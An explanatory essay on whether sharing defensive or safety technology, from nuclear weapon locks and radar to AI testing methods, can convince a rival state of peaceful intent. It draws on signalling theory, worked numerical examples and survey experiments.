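# Does Sharing Defensive or Safety Technology Convince a Rival of Peaceful Intent?

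## What does it mean for shared technology to signal peaceful intent?

States sometimes give a rival protective technology, such as a safety device, a feed of radar data or a method for testing AI systems, and they may do so partly to show that they do not intend to attack. In an early case, the United States told the Soviet Union in the early 1960s about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States had first wanted the locks for its own weapons, partly because an ally might seize one or a deranged individual might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive.

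From being told about the locks, Moscow could reasonably conclude that the Americans worried about unauthorized launches and would prefer Soviet weapons to have locks too. It could learn little about whether the Americans might attack on purpose. According to The American Prospect (1994), the US military had begun in 1957 to prepare plans for a preemptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and military and intelligence leaders presented an assessment of those plans to President Kennedy in July 1961. Having a plan does not mean having decided to carry it out, but a government could want locks and tell Moscow about them whether or not it intended to use such a plan.

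### The basic terms

The background to the problem is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic definition, which is that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. This can produce fear and an arms race even when neither side wants a war.

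Reassurance is an attempt to escape the security dilemma by persuading a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Montgomery (2006) is pessimistic about how often this can work. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, whose examples include Nikita Khrushchev's cuts to the Soviet army, he argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. How much reassurance a state needs also depends on how badly it would suffer if it trusted wrongly. Jervis points out that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, whereas a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. The same shared technology might therefore satisfy one rival and leave another as suspicious as before.

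In game theory, the sender is the party that knows something about itself and acts, and the receiver is the party that watches and draws a conclusion. With the nuclear locks, the United States was the sender and the Soviet Union the receiver. The sender's type is what the sender knows about itself and the receiver does not. In the standard example, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, takes from the economist Michael Spence, the type is a worker's ability, which an employer cannot see and has to guess from the worker's education. For rival states, the type is the sender's disposition, simplified to peaceful or aggressive. This simplification leaves out Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. A receiver might judge the sender's type correctly today and find in ten years that a new government has a different one.

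Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making, such as a president's announcement that the country wants peace. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, and a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, her answer is uninformative because she would claim to be able in either case.

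A declaration of peaceful intent is weak evidence, because a state planning an attack also wants its victim to think it peaceful. A technical description of a safety lock is easier to believe. If Washington wanted Soviet weapons to be secure against unauthorized use, it had little to gain by describing the lock wrongly. But Moscow could believe the whole description and still learn nothing about American plans.

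A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it costs the sender something now, or would cost it something later if it broke its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of an American nuclear base in a foreign country, which helps show that the United States would defend that country. Building the base costs money at the start, and Quek estimates that maintaining one in a NATO country costs about $260 million a year. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models and investment in models that are easier to interpret. CSET defines costly signals by what the sender would lose by going back on them, but its list also includes costs that the sender bears at the outset whether or not it keeps its word.

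Quek explains that a costly signal works when someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to send it, given the cost. A state could therefore spend a great deal on a gift to its rival and convey nothing about its intent if an aggressive state would have found the same gift worth the money.

A technology is dual-use if it has both a harmless or protective use and a military or harmful one. A rocket, for instance, can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, gives a narrower legal definition that covers items, including software, with both civil and military purposes. The distinction between civil and military purposes is often the wrong one for safety technology. A lock for a nuclear weapon has no civilian use, and the rival worries that it might have a threatening use as well as a protective one.

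Finally, a confidence-building measure is an agreed step that aims to reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, such as telling a neighbor in advance about a missile test, exchanging data or allowing inspections. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) uses the term more broadly. Its catalogue, *Military confidence building measures*, includes restrictions on the number of weapons in use, as well as hotlines between heads of state and covers for the barrels of ships' guns. UNODA says one short-term aim is to adjust "potentially inaccurate perceptions" of military motives. This aim is sensible if the rival's suspicion is mistaken, but an exchange that calms a rival whose suspicion is correct harms that rival.

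### Four things a sender can share

"Sharing technology" can mean handing over a working device or model, the knowledge to build one, monitoring data, or test results and warnings about incidents. These are quite different acts, and it matters which one the sender has in mind.

A working device or trained AI model gives the receiver something it can use at once without knowing how to make it. The receiver can also take it apart to learn how good the sender's design is and how it fails. If the sender relies on the same design at home, the receiver could use that knowledge to defeat it. The receiver also faces a risk, because the device might contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets its maker spy on the receiver or disable or control the device. If the receiver leaves the device uninstalled for fear of a backdoor, it won't prevent any accidents.

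Sharing knowledge of how to build the device largely avoids that problem, because the receiver can make its own version and check each part. But it reveals the state of the sender's research, including which problems the sender has solved. Knowledge is also the hardest thing to confine to one purpose, since the sender cannot take it back and the receiver may apply it elsewhere. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from the nuclear locks, saying that the United States must take care not to make Chinese AI more capable when helping to make it safer.

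Sources disagree somewhat about how serious this risk is for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, treats safety research and performance research as separate streams, so that rivals could coordinate on security while keeping their performance research to themselves. It notes that commercial labs often publish their work on evaluations and on provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more cautious. It examines whether cooperation on safety research could itself advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and it assesses four areas of research separately. The more cautious approach seems better, because the fact that companies publish their evaluations shows that they consider evaluations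 harmless to share, but is weak evidence about safety research in general.

Monitoring data are information from the sender's sensors or records, such as radar tracks, satellite images or troop positions. They give the receiver facts, many of which quickly go out of date, but no new ability to build anything. What the sender reveals about itself depends on whose activities the data describe. Satellite images of a third country show how sharp the sender's cameras are and where it was looking. A list of the sender's own units shows where its forces are. This bears much more directly on its intentions, because an army massed on the border is hard to reconcile with a peaceful purpose. But the sender decides what goes on the list, so the receiver needs a way to check it.

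A receiver learns from test results and incident warnings that something has failed, or under what conditions it might. For example, a developer could warn a competitor that a common type of test environment does not reliably keep an AI agent off the internet. The competitor can then avoid the same failure, and the developer has admitted a fault that it may not have fixed yet. RAND suggests that incident reporting and risk-management protocols may be safer subjects for US-China cooperation than technical matters, because the aim is to avoid advancing Chinese capabilities.

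A sender that wants to reassure a rival therefore faces a trade-off, because the material that is safest to share often reveals the least about the sender's plans. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage describes the same difficulty, noting that sharing the information that would show an AI project to be harmless may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He thinks the difficulty is real but not hopeless, and points out that nuclear rivals eventually worked out how to inspect each other's weapon facilities.

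### Fewer accidents, better contacts, and intent

Three claims about sharing are easy to confuse: that it reduces accidents, that it builds working relationships between people on the two sides, and that it reveals what the sender intends. Whether sharing can convince a rival of peaceful intent depends only on the third claim, which can be false even if the first two are true.

A good lock stops an unauthorized launch regardless of why the rival supplied the idea for it. According to RAND, the United States shares out of self-interest, keeping a competitor safer to assure its own safety. That is a good reason to share, but a hostile government would have it too, since it does not want to be hit by accident either.

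Working relationships can likewise survive without trust between governments. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes a meeting of Chinese and American nuclear security experts on July 28 and 29, 2026. They met outside Beijing, at a center the two countries had opened together ten years earlier. The experts evidently still find the dialogue useful, as they have met several times since 2018 even though strategic competition has, in NTI's account, derailed official engagement on the subject. RAND argues from the case of the nuclear locks that a record of engagement between specialists can be critical to later cooperation, so these contacts may prove very important. But they did not keep the official channel open, and they are not evidence that either government now thinks better of the other's intentions.

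Peaceful intent needs evidence of its own, separate from evidence of safety. On Brundage's account, showing that an AI developer is "benign" would require giving outsiders high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology. Outsiders would also need to know that its statements about risks and the uses of its systems are complete and accurate, that it is not currently planning to harm anyone, and that they would see a change of plan early enough to respond. A shared safety tool may be decent evidence that the developer takes accidents seriously, but it does very little to rule out a hostile plan, because a developer can be careful about accidents and still intend harm.

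### Two doubts

A rival may doubt that a shared tool signals peaceful intent for two reasons. The first is that the tool may serve offense as well as defense, and rivals are not neutral judges of which it serves. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in which a British line would bring "a considerable defensive advantage" and a Russian line a considerable offensive one. Even a plainly protective device like a nuclear lock can raise this suspicion. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans to install the locks were under way. The locks made those weapons safer, but they also removed an obstacle to placing more of them in Europe, which a Soviet planner could fairly have regarded as a threat.

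The other doubt is that an aggressive state might share the same tool. It may want to prevent accidents, as any state would, or it may hope to lull its rival, learn about the rival's systems, or plant a backdoor in them. If peaceful and aggressive states would both share the tool, sharing it does not help the receiver tell them apart. Montgomery similarly argues that when defense has the advantage, all states have reason to acquire defensive forces, so having them is poor evidence of good motives.

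These doubts are independent of each other. A tool with no offensive use would still be weak evidence of peaceful intent if an aggressor would happily give it away. A tool with obvious military value might be fairly convincing, since a state that planned to attack would be reluctant to strengthen its victim. Sharing is evidence of peaceful intent if it would hurt an aggressive sender more than a peaceful one. Kydd (2000) reaches a related conclusion in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Telling Moscow about a lock seems to have carried little risk for Washington, whether its intentions were peaceful or aggressive.

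## When can sharing separate a peaceful rival from an aggressive one?

Sharing should reassure a receiver only to the extent that a peaceful sender is more likely to share than an aggressive one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the receiver's estimate should change. Suppose the receiver initially thinks the sender is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. It believes a peaceful sender would share a particular safety device 90% of the time and an aggressive one 80% of the time. Out of 100 senders of each type, 90 peaceful ones and 80 aggressive ones would share. The chance that a sender who shares is peaceful is then 90 in 170, or 53%, barely above the initial 50%. If an aggressive sender would share only 20% of the time, the chance is 90 in 110, or 82%.

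A receiver that starts out suspicious is much harder to win over. If it gives only a 20% chance that the sender is peaceful, sharing raises that to 22% when aggressive senders usually share, and to 53% when they rarely do. The reason is clearer in terms of odds:

odds of peace after sharing = odds of peace before × (sharing rate of peaceful senders ÷ sharing rate of aggressive senders)

When aggressive senders rarely share, the ratio in brackets is 4.5. Multiplying the suspicious receiver's odds of 1 to 4 by 4.5 gives 4.5 to 4, only slightly better than even, so that receiver remains undecided. The same evidence would come close to convincing a neutral receiver.

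With the same numbers, where aggressive senders share 80% of the time, refusing is stronger evidence of a sender's intent than sharing. A refusal lowers the chance that the sender is peaceful from 50% to 33%, because aggressive senders refuse twice as often as peaceful ones. A government might therefore share a safety device mainly because refusing would look bad, which gives the receiver even less reason to read sharing as a sign of peaceful intent.

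In practice the receiver has to guess how often peaceful and aggressive senders share, and its conclusion depends mostly on its guess about aggressive senders. It can sensibly base that guess on what an aggressive sender would gain and lose by sharing.

### The separating condition

A sender gains something if the receiver comes to believe that it is peaceful, and it pays some cost to share. A peaceful sender will share if its gain is larger than its cost. An aggressive sender will hold back if its cost is larger than its gain. Sharing separates the two types when both of these hold:

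cost to the peaceful type < its gain from being believed

cost to the aggressive type > its gain from being believed

If these conditions hold, a receiver that sees the sender share can be certain the sender is peaceful. If sharing benefits both peaceful and aggressive senders more than it harms them, both types share (they "pool"), and the receiver's belief about the sender does not change.

Sharing usually fails to separate a peaceful state from an aggressive one if both lose the same amount by sharing. Suppose a peaceful state gains 10 from being believed, through lower arms spending and more trade. An aggressive state would get 20 from attacking a wary rival and 35 from attacking one that has relaxed its guard, so it gains 15 from being believed. If each loses 6 by sharing, both share. If each loses 12, only the aggressive state shares, so sharing becomes evidence of aggression. If each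 loses 20, neither shares. No equal loss would lead only the peaceful state to share, because the aggressive state gains more from being believed.

Sharing could distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one even if both gave up the same amount by sharing, as long as the peaceful state had more to gain from being trusted, perhaps because it expected decades of profitable trade. But the receiver would have to know this, and it fears that an aggressor would gain a lot from its trust.

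Sharing can separate a peaceful state from an aggressive one only if it reduces the sender's ability to attack. Suppose the sender gives its rival a radar design that costs 2 in money and would also reduce the value of any attack on that rival by 20. A peaceful state loses only the 2, because it was not going to attack, and gains 10. An aggressive state loses 22 to gain 15. It would end up with 13 if it shared the radar and then attacked, but 20 if it kept the radar to itself and attacked a wary rival, so it doesn't share. These figures somewhat understate the peaceful state's loss, since it can't be sure that the receiver is peaceful either, and a better radar might also protect the receiver's forces while they attack. Sharing still separates the two types as long as the peaceful state's total loss, including that risk, stays below 10.

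### Four kinds of cost

The timing of a signal's cost matters too, as does whether the sender can avoid it by behaving well. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when a government mobilizes troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer costs later if they don't follow through. Fearon's main example of tied hands is audience costs, the penalties a leader's domestic political audience imposes for going back on a threat or commitment.

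Quek noticed that a sunk cost comes immediately whatever the sender does next, while a tied-hands cost comes later and depends on what the sender does. That leaves two other combinations. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, come later whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come immediately, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would. Quek's example is a state that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce its losses if war comes.

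Quek was writing about threats, so his sender recovers its costs by fighting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts the idea to reassurance, so the sender recovers its costs by staying peaceful. Technology sharing can involve all four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Can good conduct avoid or recover it? | Example in technology sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Engineers' time, and secrets that the sender can't take back |
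| Installment | Later | No | Years of running a data feed or updating a safety tool |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to keep sharing, or a shared defense that would weaken the sender's own attack |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender recovers it by keeping its word | A joint test center that saves the sender money for as long as relations last |

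Most real signals both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops does this, because it costs money whatever happens and also improves the state's chances in a war. Giving a rival a working defense also costs money whatever happens, but it makes an attack by the sender less likely to succeed, so the sender bears most of the loss only if it attacks. This is why sharing the radar design in the example above separates a peaceful sender from an aggressive one, while an equally expensive shipment of medical equipment would not.

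In this classification, a data feed is an installment cost, which the sender bears over time. Quek notes that receivers may discount such a signal because the sender can stop it. If the sender can switch the feed off just before an attack, the feed does little to blunt the attack. A design that the receiver has already built into its own defenses is harder to withdraw. Promises to share in the future are weaker still, unless an audience will punish the leader for breaking them, because the sender gives up nothing until the time comes. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union was a promise of this kind.

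Commitment also differs from signaling. A commitment changes what the sender will do, while a signal changes what the receiver believes the sender wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction, which other scholars had often muddled. An aggressive state that constrains itself tightly enough may leave its rival safe without becoming any less aggressive.

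### Kydd's small first steps

Kydd's theory of reassurance is the best-known attempt to show that peaceful states can always find a signal that works. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model as a game in which two players each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. They then see what the other did and choose again. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. The two types value the outcomes differently:

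| Outcome for the player | Peaceful type | Aggressive type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Peaceful and aggressive players lose equally if the other side exploits them. But only an aggressive player would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it, so only an aggressive player gives something up by cooperating.

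Whether sharing can separate the two types depends mainly on how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, and treats cooperation in the first round as proof of peaceful intent. If the rounds matter equally, an aggressive player that defects at once expects to gain 2/3, from the one case in three in which its partner cooperates. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects to lose 1/3 in the first round and gain 2/3 by exploiting its partner in the second, for a total of 1/3, so it does better to defect at once. A peaceful player expects 2/3 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting, so it cooperates, and their first-round choices reveal which type each player is.

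If the first round matters only a fifth as much as the second, an aggressive player gains about 0.13 by defecting at once but 0.6 by pretending to be peaceful. It will therefore pretend, and cooperation will no longer show that a player is peaceful. If the first round matters more than twice as much as the second, a peaceful player finds cooperation too risky and defects, as an aggressive one does. With trust at one in three, the types separate only if the first round matters between about 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second.

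Such a range exists however low trust falls, which is the basis for Kydd's claim that peaceful states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." His model shows that this is true of rational states, contrary to the offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. They argue that a cooperative act will nearly always be either too safe to be informative or too dangerous for a peaceful state to risk.

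Still, the range may have limited practical use. With the payoffs above and trust at one in ten, the first step must matter 0.2 to 0.25 times as much as what comes later. That range is narrow, and governments can't measure the stakes and may well disagree about them. In Kydd's model, both sides also move at once, whereas a gift of technology is often one-sided.

The model implies that a sender should share technology that an aggressor would be hurt by giving up now. A description of a safety lock is probably too small a step. A complete set of air defenses may be too large, since a peaceful sender would worry about what the receiver might do once protected by them. A modest improvement to the receiver's ability to survive an attack fits the model better.

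### An aggressor that can afford to wait

Kydd's aggressor reveals itself because it would rather take what it can now than wait. Patell and Guest, of the research organizations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider an aggressor with strong reasons to wait. They ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, to threaten their survival. The fear is that such AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might start a preventive war to stop the United States from gaining it.

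In the model, the United States first sends a signal, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States obtains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive United States would gain a great deal from exploiting it, but a restrained one would gain nothing.

Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and an aggressive United States would gain 50 from dominating its rival. A peaceful United States would accept a signaling cost of up to 10 to avert the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate its rival afterwards. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the peaceful type. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender bears them whatever it does with its advantage. If this is right, a rival can't infer American intentions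 from an expensive gift of safety technology unless the gift itself makes domination harder or less profitable.

Even a small gain from domination makes the aggressor willing to give up more than the peaceful type, provided that war would be equally bad for both. But a peaceful government may dread war more than an aggressive one does. Suppose the peaceful type would lose 30 from war, the aggressor would lose 10, and domination were worth only 15. The peaceful type would then give up as much as 30 and the aggressor as much as 25, so a gift that meant giving up 27 would separate them. If domination were worth 50, however, no such gift would exist unless the peaceful type dreaded war more than six times as much as the aggressor. This difference therefore matters little in the situation that worries Patell and Guest.

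Tied hands work better in their model. Suppose the United States could arrange to lose at least 50 if it exploited its advantage. Even an aggressive United States would agree to this, because refusing would bring on the war, and it would then have no reason to exploit the advantage. The rival would be safe, but it would not learn which type it faced, because both types would accept the penalty.

In the radar example, by contrast, an aggressor refused to weaken its own attack because it could still profit from attacking a wary rival. In Patell and Guest's model, a wary rival strikes first, so the aggressor will accept almost any condition that gives it more time. The two types separate in this model only if the aggressive type would prefer war to leaving its advantage unused, for example because it expects the rival to catch up and become dangerous. Sharing a real defense might therefore reveal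 more about intent when the rivals don't expect a preventive war.

Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a signal has to remain convincing after the sender has become much stronger. A sum of money that looks large today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefits, and other states may no longer be able to punish the United States at all. The second difficulty is that the way a sender behaves under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them. A laboratory that shares its safety tests while several competitors are level with it might behave differently if it had a two-year lead.

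The type-shift problem is that the sender may change, not only through a new government but also because the prospect of dominance may alter what the old one wants. In the model, a rival that is completely convinced by today's signal will still hold back from war only if

chance that the sender turns aggressive ≤ cost of war to the rival ÷ cost to the rival of being dominated

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it will attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. This is a serious problem for one-time gifts, which are at most evidence about the government that made them, not about later ones. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help because it keeps the evidence current, and sharing that continues from year to year might help for the same reason.

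Reassuring the rival is much easier when it is uncertain, as it probably would be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that the United States would want to use it. Suppose it gives each a 50% chance. The chance of domination is then 12.5%, only a little above the 10% at which it would attack. A signal that cut the chance of aggressive intent from 50% to 30% would lower the total to 7.5%. By Bayes' rule, a peaceful sender would need to be about 2.3 times as likely as an aggressive one to send that signal. If the rival were certain that the advantage was coming, the signal would have to cut the chance of aggressive intent from 50% to 10%, and the ratio would need to be 9. Patell and Guest add that the rival may expect an American advantage to be temporary, so the reassurance would only need to last until the situation changes.

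So a moderately informative act of sharing might prevent a war even though it falls well short of proving peaceful intent. Sharing could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons programs, adopted to reassure a rival, might lead it to expect AI-derived weapons. A receiver would presumably draw the same conclusion if offered protection against a weapon it had not thought the sender could build.

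Their more speculative proposals, such as placing assets in escrow or building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, are meant to impose a large penalty for an attack or make one impossible, but ordinary sharing of safety tools does neither.

### Sharing that pays for itself

Sharing safety technology often benefits the sender, contrary to the assumption so far that sharing requires a sacrifice. Suppose the sender loses 1 by sharing a lock, but the lock reduces its own risk of an accidental attack by an amount worth 4. Peaceful and aggressive senders would both gain 3, even if sharing didn't change the receiver's beliefs at all. Both will therefore share, so the ratio in Bayes' rule will be close to 1 and the receiver will learn little about which type it faces.

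Patell and Guest make a related point about research on getting AI models to follow a model spec, a document that sets out how a developer intends its model to behave. Developers and governments want models to follow their specs anyway, so how much this research reveals about their intent depends on how much they would have invested by default. The same applies to sharing. Suppose a company would have spent $50 million on a safety tool for its own purposes, publishes it at no extra cost, and then spends a further $10 million adapting it to a competitor's systems. Only the $10 million could signal peaceful intent, and an aggressive company might find that worth paying too.

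Self-interested sharing may reveal a little about a state's intentions. A state that plans to attack within two years has less use for a lock that prevents accidents over the next twenty, so it may be slightly less likely to share one. But sharing a lock takes little effort, and two years of benefit may well be enough to justify it.

### Do people respond as the models predict?

The models describe what a rational receiver should conclude. Several experiments have tested how people actually judge others, using games, troop movements, an arms control agreement and threats, but participants never judged a gift of technology.

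Yoder and Haynes ran the most direct test of Kydd's theory. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, for 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. Participants played the two-round game for money, with up to $1 at stake in the second round. The computer told players their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful (one in three, one in two or two in three). It also varied the stakes of the first round from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were.

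As the theory's main mechanism implies, cooperation was better evidence that a player was peaceful when the first round mattered more. Peaceful players made less than 60% of all cooperative moves when it mattered least, so cooperation was a poor guide to type, but they made nearly 85% when it mattered most. Participants noticed this and trusted cooperation more when it was riskier. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

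However, pairs of peaceful players cooperated less than the model predicted. It predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Yoder and Haynes found that the cooperation rate, averaged over the levels of trust, peaked at just over 40%. Even when trust was high, it never rose above 54%. When trust was low, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes, where Kydd's theory is supposed to be strongest.

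Peaceful players were sometimes too suspicious. They defected in the first round 43.4% of the time under conditions in which they should have cooperated, and it cost them money. In one high-trust condition, the expected payoff was $0.91 for cooperating and $0.65 for defecting. The players who defected also drew weaker conclusions from a partner's cooperation, and they guessed types correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

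This experiment resembles technology sharing only in the structure of the choice. The participants knew the exact payoffs and odds, and nobody had to work out whether a cooperative move was secretly an offensive one. A government judging a shared radar or AI tool would have much less information. The signal would probably be weaker there, although professional analysts with months to study an offer may reason better than students.

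Outside the laboratory game, people seem to judge conciliatory and aggressive acts by different standards. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public. Respondents took the mobilization of even a small part of another state's army as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Anyone can understand that withdrawing troops reduces a state's ability to attack, but it takes an expert to explain how sharing a technology affects the sender's forces. A public that discounts troop withdrawals therefore seems unlikely to give more credit to shared technology.

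The receiver's existing views also matter. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so they drove opinion further apart. Bayes' rule implies that a suspicious receiver will remain fairly suspicious after seeing good evidence, but this finding suggests that suspicious people also treat the same evidence as weaker. The Iran case is closer to technology sharing than a laboratory game is, because it involved a real rival and a dual-use technology. But Iran was accepting limits on its own program, which is a more obvious sacrifice than giving a tool away.

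Patell and Guest cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) for the claim that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. They also report that Takei (2025) concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Both results concern promises and the record of whoever makes them. They suggest that sharing technology could be more convincing when the sender has a history of restraint, but they don't show that sharing would reassure a rival more than that history already does.

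Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory and had sent a signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

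| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In Quek's study, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost for sunk costs, tied hands and installments. Even a high installment cost was not reliably more convincing than none. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. If reassurance works similarly, a token contribution to a rival's safety will achieve little, and senders should look for arrangements that let them recover some of the cost if peace holds. But reassurance may well work differently, because a country making a threat wants to seem more willing to fight than it may be, while a country offering reassurance wants to seem less willing. Quek also used unnamed countries so that participants would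 have no prior opinion of them, whereas a real rival's prior opinion of the sender is most of the difficulty.

All of these participants judged alone, but governments usually interpret signals in groups. In a large experiment on group decisions, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less after getting new information. Resolve is willingness to fight for something, which isn't the same as aggressive intent. But if groups are equally slow to revise their views of intent, a committee that starts out convinced that its rival is hostile will probably still think so after learning that the rival has shared technology.

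## Can a rival tell a defensive technology from an offensive one?

A gift of radar can distinguish a peaceful sender from an aggressive one only if both sides agree that the radar would hinder an attack. Rivals often disagree about this. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity varies over time, depending on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

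Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One way to judge this is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
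|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | One state's arms still worry another, but both can feel fairly safe. Jervis thinks most of history looks like this. |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, but defending themselves may cost too much. | Peaceful states can defend themselves without alarming anyone, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying offensive arms. |

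A state's choice of arms can show peaceful intent only when others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Even then, if offense has a large advantage, a peaceful state may buy offensive arms because relying on defensive ones is too risky. When defense has the advantage, a peaceful state can do without offensive arms, so going without them is evidence of peaceful intent.

Having defensive arms is much less informative, as Montgomery noted, because aggressors want them too. Jervis cites Germany's foreign minister, who said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. Even immobile forts would free Germany to put pressure on its eastern neighbors. Similarly, if a sender shares a defensive tool but keeps all its offensive forces, a rival learns little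 about how the sender plans to use those forces.

### How a shield can help an attacker

Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range. According to Jervis, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. The missiles kept Israeli planes away from the advancing Egyptian troops.

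A missile shield can help a nuclear attacker by weakening the victim's retaliation. Suppose a country has 500 nuclear missiles, and its rival has a shield that can shoot down 40. If the country strikes first with all of them, 460 get through, and the shield makes almost no difference. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 450 of the missiles on the ground, the country has only 50 left to fire back, and the shield can stop 40 of those.

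The rival may sincerely want the shield to stop a missile or two launched by accident. It would work well for that, but the country cannot tell from the shield alone whether the rival wants it for that purpose or to support a first strike. Sharing missile defenses would not help much, because both states would then own a shield that worked best for whichever of them struck first.

Jervis concludes that if nuclear deterrence keeps the peace through each side's ability to destroy the other's cities, a state threatens its rival by protecting its own cities. For this reason, some arms controllers in the 1970s opposed defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they would protect a state's ability to retaliate.

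Jervis thought that a state could build more submarine-launched missiles without endangering its rival's deterrent. These missiles could destroy cities in retaliation, but they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were not the main weapon for hunting the other side's submarines. A state could also show restraint by not developing the means to find and sink its rival's missile submarines. But the United States wanted anti-submarine forces to protect shipping to Europe in a long war. Jervis believed it could design forces for that job without threatening Soviet missile submarines, though not easily.

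### Is it the weapon or the strategy?

Critics object that whether a weapon is offensive depends on how its owner plans to use it. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." The tank is the usual example. German tanks led the breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but a French armored reserve in the right place could have cut it off.

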